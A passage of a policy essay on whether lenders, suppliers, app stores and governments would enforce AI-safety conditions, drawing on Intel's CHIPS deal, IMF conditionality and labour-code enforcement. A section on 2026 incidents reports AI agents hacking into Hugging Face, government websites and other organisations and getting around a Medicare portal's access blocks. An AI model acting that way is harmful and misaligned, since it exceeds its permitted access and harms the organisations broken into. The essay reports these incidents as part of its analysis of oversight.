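| Share of excess cash | Contract | Dropped |
| Five-year limits on buybacks | Contract | Dropped |
| Childcare, climate and research spending plans | Contract | Dropped |
| Regular progress reports and broad audit rights | Mostly contract | Dropped |
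| Commitments to workers | Statute, with details in the contract | Statutory commitments kept, details dropped |
| Recovery of funds for late projects | Statute, with details in the contract | Kept, but with a new definition of completion |
| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Statute | Kept |
| Limits on expansion in China | Statute | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing | Statute | Kept, but possibly for a shorter time |

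Intel told investors that the Commerce Department could still demand repayment of some or all of the money if the company broke a remaining condition. Intel also still could not sell control of the company to a foreign entity of concern.

This threat has little force against late projects. The original contract treated a project as complete when Intel had reached nearly all of that project's milestones. Under Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025), every project counts as complete once Intel has spent a total of $7.865 billion across all of them, and Intel certified that it had already spent that much. Intel could leave the Ohio plant unfinished without owing anything under this rule. It could also move Ohio's $1.5 billion to other sites, as long as no project received more than $3 billion.

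The amendment changed the definition of completion but not the deadlines. Because the contract required notice to Congress only for a change to a deadline, the department could argue that it did not have to notify Congress.

The new definition may also have weakened a guardrail. The contract limits joint research only until the "period of performance" ends, which is now at completion. Under a literal reading, the limit expired as soon as Intel had spent the money. Intel told investors that the limit still applied, and a court might well agree, since the parties expressly kept the guardrails. But the statute applies only during an award's "applicable term", so how long a condition set by Congress lasts can depend on how a contract defines a date.

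### How other recipients fared

Samsung renegotiated its award before signing. In December 2024, the Commerce Department cut the proposed $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion, after Samsung had reduced its planned investment in Texas. Conditional funding is supposed to work this way, with the government paying less for a smaller project.

The department left its $6.6 billion award to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in place. Sims reports in *US government takes 10% stake in Intel in unusual bid* that officials were not seeking shares in TSMC or the American memory-chip maker Micron, because both had already promised to invest more in the United States. TSMC had pledged another $100 billion in March 2025.

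Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre, lost all its funding. Two days before the Intel amendment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared Natcast's agreement, worth up to $7.4 billion, invalid, saying officials had created the organisation unlawfully. Unlike Intel, Natcast had no factories to build or shares to offer. Intel's original contract had required it to join the research centre for at least five years, and the amendment also removed that requirement.

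### Rescue or bargain?

The government may have given up the conditions because it needed Intel to succeed. Intel was the only American company trying to make the most advanced chips, and it had fallen behind Samsung and TSMC. Withholding money because a factory was late would have made the factory even later. This explains why the department paid early, but not why the government took shares, since it could have rescued Intel without them.

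The deal's origins look more like a bargain. The department proposed it, and Intel's filing describes the shares as compensation for the department's willingness to permit the payments. An Intel shareholder has since sued over the deal. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that the lawsuit cites Intel's notes of a call with a Commerce Department lawyer, who warned that the board could face unpredictable consequences if it refused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), the suit also accuses the board of agreeing without knowing all the terms. These are one side's claims, and the newspaper's account is an opinion column. But TSMC's treatment also suggests a bargain, since officials did not ask for its shares once it had promised them more investment.

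Both explanations are partly true, because Intel's weakness gave the government its leverage. The officials who made the bargain also gave up little that they valued. The Biden administration had negotiated the workforce and climate terms, and the Trump administration was removing similar terms from other federal contracts. The shares were worth more than the claim on Intel's excess cash that the government gave up. The department kept the limits on China, which it valued and could not repeal by contract.

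It also added a new condition through a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each. At $95, the price at which Intel sold new shares in August 2026, this right would be worth roughly $18 billion, more than twice the original grant, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

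### The government as shareholder and enforcer

If Intel expands in China, the Commerce Secretary can waive repayment provided the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. His department now owns Intel shares, and the 275 million it received at closing were worth about $26 billion at the August 2026 price. Recovering the whole award would bring in $7.865 billion, but a 30% fall in the share price would cost the department about as much. Repayment alone would probably not cause such a fall, because Intel raised $20 billion from investors in a single sale. Investors might react more strongly if they thought the government had turned against the company.

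No one has publicly accused Intel of breaking its remaining conditions, so nobody can yet say whether owning the shares has made the department more lenient. An older case is inconclusive. The US government owned much of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009, when some of the company's cars had a faulty ignition switch that could disable the airbags. In 2010 the federal road safety agency decided not to investigate the airbag failures, but it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares.

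Owning shares in Intel gave the Commerce Department little formal power over the company. The department has no board seat and must vote as the board recommends, with exceptions such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. If it held shares in an AI developer on the same terms, it would have to vote against any safety proposal from another shareholder that the board opposed.

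The government's informal influence seems greater. Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971* cites a Semafor report that Tan contacted Lutnick before the August 2026 share sale and that Lutnick approved it. Intel's summary of the 2025 deal lists no right of approval. Officials could use such influence to ask for more safety testing or, just as easily, a faster release, and outsiders might never learn of either request.

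In August 2025, White House adviser Kevin Hassett called the Intel deal a very special situation but expected more deals, according to Reporter.gr's *Χάσετ*, a Greek report. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the administration had acquired stakes in dozens of public companies by December 2026.

### Safety conditions on public money for AI

Suppose the government gave the developer in the running example $2 billion towards a data centre, on condition that it released no model without the evaluator's confirmation. If governments drop conditions to keep important companies alive, this condition would be safest while the developer was financially healthy and had strong competitors, and at risk once the developer ran short of money or the government came to depend on its models. If governments trade conditions for things they value more, even a healthy developer could get out of it by offering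 shares, a larger investment or better terms for the military.

Congress could better protect the safety condition by writing it into the statute, along with the definitions of "release" and "confirmation". Intel's amendment shows why the definitions matter. The statute should also require the department to publish any waiver, or any change to any part of the contract, before it takes effect.

The department should hold back some of the money after the building is finished, for example by withholding part of each year's grant until the evaluator reports that the developer has complied. When the Commerce Department paid Intel the rest of its award at once, it gave up the power to withhold money and kept only the right to demand it back, which is slower and risks a lawsuit.

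A warrant could also let the government buy shares cheaply if the developer released an unconfirmed model. This penalty would not depend on the developer having cash. The trigger would be harder to define than a 51% ownership stake. Because the government would profit from the breach, an independent fund should hold the warrant instead. An agency that owns no shares in the developer should decide whether to enforce the other conditions.

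A grant to a company that only owns the data centre would not bind the developers that rent its machines. The grant contract would need a flow-down clause to cover those developers.

Tax credits leave even less room for a negotiated condition, because a company that meets the legal requirements can claim one without signing an award contract. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Congress would have to put any safety condition on that credit in the tax law itself. It has already put a condition on expansion in China in the law for the chip credit, and a company that breaks it may have to repay the credit.

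## Lending to states that the lender cannot afford to cut off

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and foreign debts. It attaches policy conditions to most of its loans, a practice called conditionality, and publishes many of the results. The IMF does not lend for profit, but it still often pays governments that have broken their promises.

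### How an IMF programme works

A borrowing government describes its promises in a letter of intent. According to the IMF, some are prior actions, which the government must take before the IMF approves the loan or completes a review. Others are quantitative performance criteria, measurable limits on, for example, the budget deficit or the central bank's reserves of foreign currency. Structural benchmarks cover reforms that are harder to measure, such as changes to state-owned companies.

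Suppose a government promises the IMF that its central bank will hold $10 billion in reserves at the end of June, but it holds only $8 billion. The government normally cannot draw the next instalment of its loan. IMF staff discuss the shortfall with the government and report to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member countries. The Board may grant a waiver if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for example because the shortfall was small or temporary. The Board can also lower later targets.

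After a breach, the IMF's money stops until its Board votes to resume it, whereas a bank that has already paid out a loan has to decide to act. But the countries that supply the money also decide whether to forgive the breach, because the Board's votes are weighted by what each country contributes to the IMF. The United States has the largest share of votes, about 16.5%.

The IMF's guidelines call for uniform treatment of its members. But according to a 2002 IMF paper, some of its guidance, including the guidance on waivers, had been "interpreted so loosely as to have lost much of its force". The IMF adopted new guidelines that year. Its 2005 review found that waivers of structural conditions had not become rarer, but that governments were carrying out more of the waived conditions, so a waiver can postpone a promise without cancelling it.

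### Fewer conditions for useful countries

Even before a favoured borrower breaks any loan conditions, shareholders can help it by asking for fewer of them. This is hard to study because a country's economic troubles may affect both its importance to other governments and its loan terms. Three economists partly avoided this problem by studying the United Nations Security Council. Ten of its 15 members hold temporary two-year seats, and a seat makes a country's vote more valuable for reasons that have little to do with its economy.

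*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) found that, among 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, by Dreher and colleagues, examined up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions. The researchers conclude that the IMF's main shareholders trade softer terms for influence over the Council.

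Counting loan conditions gives trivial and painful ones equal weight, and research on the World Bank suggests that this matters. Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, analysed the wording of 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021. When they counted conditions, they found the usual influence of powerful shareholders, but when they used the text to measure strictness, the results were different. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) also used text analysis, and found that the Bank's conditions varied a lot over time but not across borrowers. It attributes the change over time to the Bank's own search for legitimacy rather than to control by donors.

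### Shorter suspensions for countries with powerful friends

The evidence on enforcement by lenders is more worrying. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long each country had to wait after a suspension before it could draw on IMF money again.

The suspensions were mostly automatic. Stone cites a survey by IMF researchers in which 70% of programmes in the 1990s stopped at some point because the borrower had not complied. In his own data, a steep fall in reserves predicted a suspension, but none of his measures of compliance predicted how long the suspension would last.

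Political ties were associated with shorter suspensions. Stone estimated that a country receiving the least American aid would stay suspended for almost 24 months, compared with less than six for a country receiving the most. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees, was associated with a suspension almost 17 months shorter, and Commonwealth membership with one about a year shorter. These estimates are imprecise. The effect of American aid could be as small as 4.7 months, and that of Commonwealth membership as small as two weeks.

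Countries with such ties also broke their loan conditions more often, so the IMF suspended their loans more often, though for shorter periods. Egypt, at the top of the aid scale, had what Stone calls virtual immunity from IMF conditions in the early 1990s because of its role in Middle Eastern politics.

Stone found that the IMF's enforcement was weakest in the countries that its main shareholders cared about, which suggests that the shareholders were responsible. Some economists blamed the IMF's staff, who can justify a larger budget by lending more. If they were right, enforcement should have been strictest in those countries, because the shareholders would have watched the staff more closely there. Stone recommends making the IMF more independent of its shareholders.

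The best defence of leniency is that cutting off a fragile country could lead to violence. Stone tested this and found no sign that coup attempts were rarer in countries whose programmes were in good standing. Cabinet governments in good standing did last more than a year longer, on his best estimate. This gives a friendly shareholder a motive to get lending resumed.

His method could overstate the importance of a country's connections, as he partly acknowledges. The economic data leave out some of the reforms that the IMF was waiting for, and well-connected countries may have carried those out sooner.

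In 2009 the economist Christopher Kilby examined the World Bank's payments to 97 countries between 1984 and 2005 under loans that required economic reforms. The payments depended less on economic performance for countries that tended to vote with the United States at the UN. *Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank* later traced this result to years when the president's party did not control Congress. A president who cannot get foreign aid through Congress may have more reason to help an ally through the Bank.

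The studies that find little political influence cover the terms of World Bank loans, so they do not contradict Stone or Kilby on what happens after a country fails to comply. The data on enforcement are old, though. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has announced a study of political considerations in the IMF's work (*Progress Report to the IMFC*, 2026).

### Argentina's loans

Argentina is the IMF's largest debtor. In April 2026 it owed more than $57 billion, 34.5% of all the IMF's outstanding loans (MercoPress, *IMF approves second review of Argentina program, unlocking US$1 billion disbursement*, 2026).

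Most of this debt goes back to June 2018, when the Board approved a loan of $50 billion. The peso kept falling, and by October Argentina needed more money as well as waivers for conditions it had not met. The staff report on the first review, the IMF's *Argentina* (2018), presented both requests to the Board together. The Board approved both, raising the loan to about $57 billion, the largest in the IMF's history. The IMF stopped lending after President Mauricio Macri lost a primary election in August 2019 and the peso collapsed, but by then it had lent about $44 billion.

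Later programmes have largely helped Argentina repay the earlier ones. The IMF's Board approved one in March 2022, and three months later the government asked it to modify the performance criteria (IMF, *Argentina*, 2022). In April 2025 the Board approved another $20 billion over four years, in the IMF's 23rd agreement with Argentina. The IMF paid $12 billion at once, so Argentina had 60% of the money before the first review.

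Rebuilding the central bank's reserves was a main condition of the 2025 programme. The table shows the three tests the reviews have covered so far.

| Date of test | Net reserves | What the IMF did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2025 | Below target | Waived the breach, paid $2 billion and lowered later targets |
| End of December 2025 | $10 billion below target | Completed the review in May 2026, paid $1 billion and changed the June target |
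| End of June 2026 | About $4 billion above target | Reached a staff agreement in October; the Board has yet to vote on $900 million |

The IMF had already lowered the December target, because its first relaxation covered targets through 2026, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026). Info San Pedro's *El FMI desembolsó US$ 1.000 millones* (2026), a local report on the IMF's findings, gives several causes for the second miss, including investors moving money abroad before the October 2025 elections and the government selling dollars to support the peso. The IMF's staff report (2026) contains requests for a waiver and for new June targets that took the shortfall into account, so Argentina did not have to make up the whole $10 billion by June.

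The IMF had economic reasons to be lenient. Argentina had a budget surplus before interest payments, and inflation was much lower than in 2023, so the Board could argue that the programme was still working. The breach still led to almost five months of negotiations over the second review.

But the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, also wanted the Argentine government to succeed. In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed to support the peso with a $20 billion currency swap, effectively a credit line in dollars. President Trump said that the United States would be less generous if President Javier Milei's side lost that month's elections. This does not prove that the United States persuaded the IMF to grant the waivers, and the size of Argentina's debt gave the IMF its own reason to do so.

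Argentina's reserves have since improved. Its central bank bought about $16 billion of foreign currency in 2026, according to The Rio Times' *IMF Nears US$900 Million Payout to Argentina* (2026). El Día's *El Fondo discutirá la tercera revisión de metas* (2026) reports that reserves beat the June target by $4 billion. A lower target made it easier to beat, but the purchases suggest that a condition can still influence a government that has been forgiven twice.

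Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, reports that the budget surplus required for 2026 also fell, from 2.2% of national output to 1.4%. In early December, the Board was due to consider the third review later that month. Claudio Loser, a former head of the IMF's Latin America department, expects the programme to become somewhat less harsh before the presidential election of October 2027.

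### When the debt weakens the threat

Stone argues that a lender gains about as much from a reputation for strictness whichever borrower it punishes, but that punishing an important borrower costs more. In a simplified form, the lender enforces a condition only if:

*R* > *q* × *L* × *D* + *P*

Here *R* is the value of the reputation and *D* is the borrower's debt to the lender. Withholding an instalment raises the chance of default by *q*, and in a default the lender would lose a share *L* of the debt. *P* is any other loss to the lender or its owners, such as the fall of a friendly government.

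Suppose one borrower owes a lender $500 million and another owes $50 billion. Withholding an instalment from either raises its chance of default by 5 percentage points, and the lender would lose 20% of the debt in a default. The expected loss from withholding is then $5 million for the small borrower and $500 million for the large one. If a reputation for strictness is worth $100 million to the lender, it will cut off the small borrower and pay the large one, even if *P* is zero.

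The large borrower can work out that the lender cannot afford to cut it off, so it has less reason to comply. Stone points out that both sides could be better off if the lender could bind itself in advance to treat everyone strictly, because important countries could then make promises that others would believe.

A lender in this position may keep lending so that it gets repaid. Argentina is due to pay the IMF about $332 million on 24 December 2026 and $873 million on 1 February 2027, according to La Nación's *El directorio del FMI tratará a mediados de mes la tercera revisión* (2026). Together these payments exceed the $900 million instalment the IMF's Board is considering. Refusing the instalment would make repayment to the IMF less certain.

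The IMF has had special rules for unusually large loans since 2002. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2025 IEO Annual Report* (2025) describes an evaluation that found the rules were an improvement on the earlier case-by-case approach, but had gaps in their design and application.

### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

Argentina could not borrow on the international bond markets in April 2026, yet it still obtained waivers from the IMF. A large AI developer has many other sources of money, and one with as much cash as Anthropic could repay the $2 billion loan in the running example. The bank could therefore call in the loan without fearing a default, but the threat of this would not worry the developer. The bank would also lose a valuable client if it called in the loan.

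A large supplier's position is closer to the IMF's. SpaceX reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, close to Argentina's share of the IMF's loans. But SpaceX could rent its machines to another customer.

The IMF also has a stronger reason to enforce its conditions than a bank would have to enforce a safety covenant. A country without reserves may be unable to repay, so a missed reserves target threatens the IMF's own money. Releasing a model early would seldom threaten the bank's money. In this respect, a bank would probably be less strict than the IMF has been.

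Other reasons for the IMF's leniency would not apply to a bank. Cutting off a country can hurt millions of people who had no part in the breach. La Nación cites a university survey that put poverty in Argentina at 43.4% in 2026. A bank would seldom cause hardship on that scale by refusing a profitable developer more credit. Most banks also have no foreign policy, although a government that lent to a developer might want the developer's models for its military.

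The automatic suspension in IMF loans would be useful in a safety covenant. The contract could stop all further lending after an unconfirmed release and let it resume only when an outside body agreed. Stone's findings suggest that this body should not include the developer's lenders, shareholders or main customers, since politics influenced IMF lending mostly when the Board decided to resume it.

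Complying on time also matters more for AI safety than for most IMF conditions. Argentina missed its reserves target in December and bought much of the missing currency in the following months. A developer that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot make up for the breach later in the same way.

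## Would a counterparty enforce a term that protects the public?

The IMF belongs to governments, and it still forgives borrowers that its main shareholders care about. Most of the parties that could hold a safety covenant over an AI developer are businesses, which have even less reason to be strict on the public's behalf. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the contract.
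2. Enforcing the covenant costs the counterparty money, and perhaps a valuable business partner.
3. The counterparty can sell the developer a waiver instead.
4. If several counterparties hold the same right, each can leave the task to another.

The sceptic concludes that nobody will enforce the covenant.

### A simple calculation

A counterparty that cares only about money will enforce the covenant if:

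*s* × *H* > *V* + *c* + *w*

Here *H* is the harm to the public that enforcement would prevent, and *s* is the share of that harm the counterparty would bear. *V* is the profit the counterparty would lose if the developer took its business elsewhere, *c* is the cost of enforcing, such as lawyers' fees, and *w* is what the developer would pay for a waiver.

Suppose the bank in the running example expects a forbidden release to cause $10 billion of damage. Enforcing the covenant would cost the bank $1 billion in future business, $20 million in expenses and a $50 million waiver fee it would otherwise collect. The total is $1.07 billion, so the bank enforces only if it would bear more than 10.7% of the damage. Its actual share would probably be a small fraction of 1%. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

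| Change to the example | Share of the harm the bank must bear before it enforces |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| The bank can't charge for a waiver | 10.2% |
| The bank keeps its income from the developer either way | 0.7% |
| Both of these | 0.2% |
| The harm is $100 billion | 1.07% |
| The harm is $1 billion | 107% |

Protecting the bank's income makes a large difference here, while a ban on selling waivers makes little because the fee is small compared with the lost business. In the last row, the bank would not enforce even if all the harm fell on it. A 10% chance of $10 billion in damage gives the same result, since the expected harm is $1 billion.

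Enforcement also costs the bank much more than it costs society. A waiver fee only moves money from the developer to the bank, and another bank would gain most of the business the bank lost. Society's costs are the $20 million in expenses and the delay, which costs the developer $90 million if it lasts 30 days. Society would gain from enforcement that prevented more than $110 million of harm, but a bank that bore 1% of the harm would not enforce unless doing so prevented at least $107 billion of harm.

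Tomei and colleagues use a formula for investors that has the same gap. It calculates an AI investment's value as its expected private return minus an allowance for risk, and it leaves out harm to other people unless the investor chooses to add it.

### How the law could raise the counterparty's share

Contract law does little to protect the public when a counterparty chooses not to enforce a term. According to Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022), most scholars and judges accept that it aims to advance the legitimate interests of the parties, with only a few exceptions for agreements that harm others. If the bank waived the covenant and criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, the bank would probably owe the hospital nothing.

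In *Protecting Third Parties in Contracts*, Kishanthi Parella, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, points to failed lawsuits over forced labour, child labour and environmental damage in supply chains. She argues that companies are less likely to prevent these harms when they face so little legal risk. Her 2022 paper *Contractual Stakeholderism* proposes a new duty in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs outside contract. Companies would have to consider outsiders' interests whenever carrying out a contract put those outsiders at risk.

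If courts extended this duty to waivers, victims could sue a bank that had sold one without reading the evaluator's report. The bank would then bear more of the harm, perhaps enough to change its decision. But a bank with no safety covenant would have nothing to waive, so banks might also respond to the duty by refusing to accept such covenants.

A counterparty may also hesitate because it could owe damages if it stops performing to protect the public. Hoffman and Hwang write in *The Social Cost of Contract* (2021) that courts almost always enforce contracts, even those that harm outsiders, but they also found exceptions, especially in epidemics. In 1916 a fair in Connecticut backed out of a contract to hold a baby show because polio was spreading among children. Walter Hanford, who was to supply the babies, sued. The court held that he could not recover damages if the show would have endangered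 public health.

A cloud provider that shut down a dangerous model without a clear right to do so could cite Hanford's case, but it would be relying on a rare exception. The provider would be much safer with an express right to suspend service.

### Reputation, rivalry and unused rights

If the bank does nothing and the public blames it for an attack, it may also lose customers or face new regulation. With a 1% share of the $10 billion in harm, the bank bears $100 million, so these other costs would have to exceed $970 million before it enforced the term. They might reach that level after a disaster, but the bank has to decide beforehand, when few people know about the release.

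A counterparty that competes with the developer might profit from a delay. Musk's claim that SpaceX can reclaim its machines from Anthropic raises this problem. A rival is more likely than a bank to enforce a safety term, but it may also use a trivial breach as an excuse to hold the developer back. A contract that lets the rival act only on the evaluator's written finding would reduce this risk while keeping some of the rivalry's benefit to the public.

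A counterparty can also influence the developer without using its right. Suppose an early release would earn the developer $90 million, but losing its main supplier of computing power would cost it $1.8 billion. The developer should wait if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the supplier will cut it off. The supplier can have this influence without a record of strictness, as long as the developer can't be sure what the supplier will do.

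This is probably the best reply to the sceptic, who has shown at most that enforcement is unlikely. But the developer can also estimate what the supplier would lose by enforcing, because it knows roughly how much it pays the supplier. Each breach the supplier doesn't act on also makes its next threat less convincing.

### When several parties hold the right

Suppose any one of five suppliers could stop the release by suspending service. Each would bear 1% of the $10 billion, so stopping the release saves each of them $100 million. The supplier that suspends service pays $70 million. Any of them would do so if it were the only supplier, but each would rather another did it.

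The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. If the suppliers all reason in the same way and cannot coordinate, each stays passive with the probability *q* at which acting and waiting are equally attractive. With *n* suppliers:

*q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 70 / 100

With five suppliers, each one's chance of staying passive, *q*, is about 0.915, so the chance that all five do is *q*<sup>5</sup>, or 64%. With two suppliers, the chance that both stay passive is 49%. A single supplier would certainly act. Giving more parties the right to enforce can therefore make enforcement less likely, unless the contract says who must act first.

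### What buyers did with supplier labour codes

Many companies already ask suppliers for promises that protect people outside the contract. The legal scholar Michael Vandenbergh found in a 2007 study that more than half of the largest companies in eight retail and industrial sectors imposed environmental requirements on suppliers. Reputation and public pressure are evidently strong enough to get such terms into contracts. Enforcing the terms costs more than including them, and companies have a worse record of doing it.

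The most evidence comes from codes on pay and working conditions. Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's audits of more than 800 factories in 51 countries, and reported in 2007 that conditions at almost 80% of its suppliers had stayed the same or worsened. In 2020 Matthew Amengual, Greg Distelhorst and Danny Tobin matched factory audits with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer known for taking labour conditions seriously. The retailer dropped factories with very poor conditions, but factories that improved did not get more orders, and those that got worse tended to get more.

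The researchers found no sign that the worse factories were cheaper. They blame the difficulty of moving orders between suppliers, which corresponds to *V* in the formula. An earlier study by Distelhorst and Locke of about 2,000 factories was more encouraging. Factories that met the buyers' standards received about 4% more orders, mostly in the clothing industry.

A retailer enforcing a labour code can usually find another factory, but a bank that loses a leading AI developer as a client has few others to replace it. Enforcing safety terms against AI developers would therefore probably be harder than enforcing labour codes against factories.

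Enforcement became stricter when people without a commercial interest gained the right to enforce. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected some of the building's factories for Western buyers. Trade unions and more than 200 clothing brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which independent engineers inspected factories and published their findings. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it did not make its suppliers carry out repairs.

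In 2016 two international union federations brought cases against two brands. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mainly to repair factories. By 2018 the factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The unions sold nothing to the brands and represented the people at risk, so none of the sceptic's premises applied to them. But the brands signed only after a disaster, and the possible victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack have no union.

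### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. In September, OpenAI reported incidents on US government sites, which DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

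Australia had a similar case. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in June an agent researching public spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

No government is publicly known to have responded by using a contractual right. The US government expanded its use of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 became available to federal agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise in early August, a few weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in the July attack, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and began a forensic investigation, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to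 inform his government. A state can take all of Australia's steps without being a customer. In the clearest example that year of a government using its power as a customer, the Pentagon instead pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude.

Investors and business customers may have acted privately after the incidents. Companies seldom announce that they have cancelled a subscription or asked for a security audit, so the lack of news is weak evidence that they did nothing.

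The incidents are a weak test of the sceptic's argument, because counterparties had little to enforce. The agents were working on the developers' own tests and research, and the developers' standard contracts contain no commitments to customers about either. The GSA clause, which lets agencies suspend a model at any time, took effect only on 19 October. An agency could still have ended its orders, since federal contracts usually let the government terminate for its own convenience. But it would have lost a tool its staff relied on, over conduct that did not breach any term it had agreed with OpenAI.

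### Apple, Google and Grok

Apple and Google had a much clearer right to act in January 2026, when people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Developers agree to follow the rules of Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store, and Apple and Google can reject an update or remove an app that breaks those rules.

Google's rules were especially clear. The Ars Technica article *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* reports that in 2023 Google banned apps with non-consensual sexual content made by deepfake or similar technology. Yet Google's store still rated Grok as suitable for teenagers, and Google had taken no action by 12 January.

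By then Google and Apple were under public pressure. On 9 January three Democratic senators told both companies to remove Grok and X, the social network xAI had built Grok into, until X fixed the violations. Republic World's *Democratic US Senators Demand Apple, Google Take X and Grok Off* (2026) carries Reuters' account. Five days later 28 organisations made a similar demand in a letter to Google, published in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

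Apple did use its right, but privately. It told the senators so in a 30 January letter, which NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarises the letter. Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content. It rejected the first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected the next version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved Grok after more changes, having concluded that it had improved substantially.

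Apple's enforcement is the strongest evidence here against the sceptic. Apple used a contractual right to protect people outside the contract, and it asked for a safer product instead of a fee. xAI responded by limiting what users could do with images of real people. The enforcement was only partly successful as a safety measure, since NBC News found that users could still get around some of the limits by rewording their requests.

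Apple would also have lost little money by removing Grok. It takes a commission of up to 30% on subscriptions sold through its store, but Grok's share of its revenue was tiny. The greater risk was probably legal. Musk's companies had sued Apple in August 2025, claiming that it favoured ChatGPT over Grok, and removing Grok would have given them new material for the case. Apple also had a reason to act that a bank would lack. It defends its control over the App Store in court partly by arguing that the store is safer than other sources of apps, and the senators warned that ignoring Grok would undermine that argument.

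Google is not known to have taken any similar step, though it had the same right and faced much of the same pressure. A clear rule and a public outcry therefore did not guarantee a visible response.

Both companies had acted faster a few months earlier. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, in October 2025 after US Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Google said it had removed similar apps. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X* contrasts those removals with the companies' inaction on Grok. ICEBlock had a single independent developer, while Grok belonged to one of the world's richest men. The ease of dropping the developer and the complainant's power seem to predict enforcement better than the harm to the public does.

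In May, 55 groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined them. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. In October, Apple rewrote its guidelines to ban apps that hide "nudify" features behind an ordinary photo editor. Sherman (2026), a campaigner who wants the app stores prosecuted, argues in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's rules already covered these apps. She is right that a clearer rule does little if nobody checks compliance.

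In November, Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cited research that nudify apps were still widely available in both app stores and had earned more than $100 million. Some developers added the banned features in an update after the stores had approved the app. An AI developer could similarly pass the evaluator's tests and then change the model, so a safety covenant should require a new confirmation after any significant change.

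### Ways to make enforcement more likely

The case of the Bangladesh unions suggests that the right to enforce a term should belong to someone who loses nothing by using it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Most counterparties hear about a breach too late, but an embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous model months before its release.

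Knowing about a breach does not give the evaluator power to stop it. A developer can withdraw a public commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The embedded evaluators would need a contract that guarantees their access for a fixed period and gives them the same protections as the evaluator in the running example.

How evaluators are paid matters too. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected cut their emissions. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that selects the evaluators.

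An evaluator that also had to sue the developer might lose the staff's cooperation, so a separate outside body should hold the right to enforce. An association of hospitals would be a good candidate, because its members would suffer from the attacks that the covenant is meant to prevent. The contract should name the association and give it money for a lawsuit. Otherwise the cost of suing, *c*, could be enough to deter it, since $20 million is more than most non-profits can spend on a single case.

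An automatic stop on lending, which only the outside body could lift, would help a bank afraid of losing its client. The developer would have less reason to blame the bank and take its business elsewhere, so *V* would fall. But a mistaken finding would also stop the lending, so the developer should have a quick way to appeal to a second evaluator.

The contract could require the bank to publish every waiver and its reasons within a few days. This would expose the bank to criticism while there was still time to stop the release. In Apple's case, the public did not learn until April that the company had rejected and then approved Grok in January. If Apple had had to explain its approval at the time, journalists could have tested the approved version straight away. The bank's notice would have to leave out details that could help criminals misuse the model.

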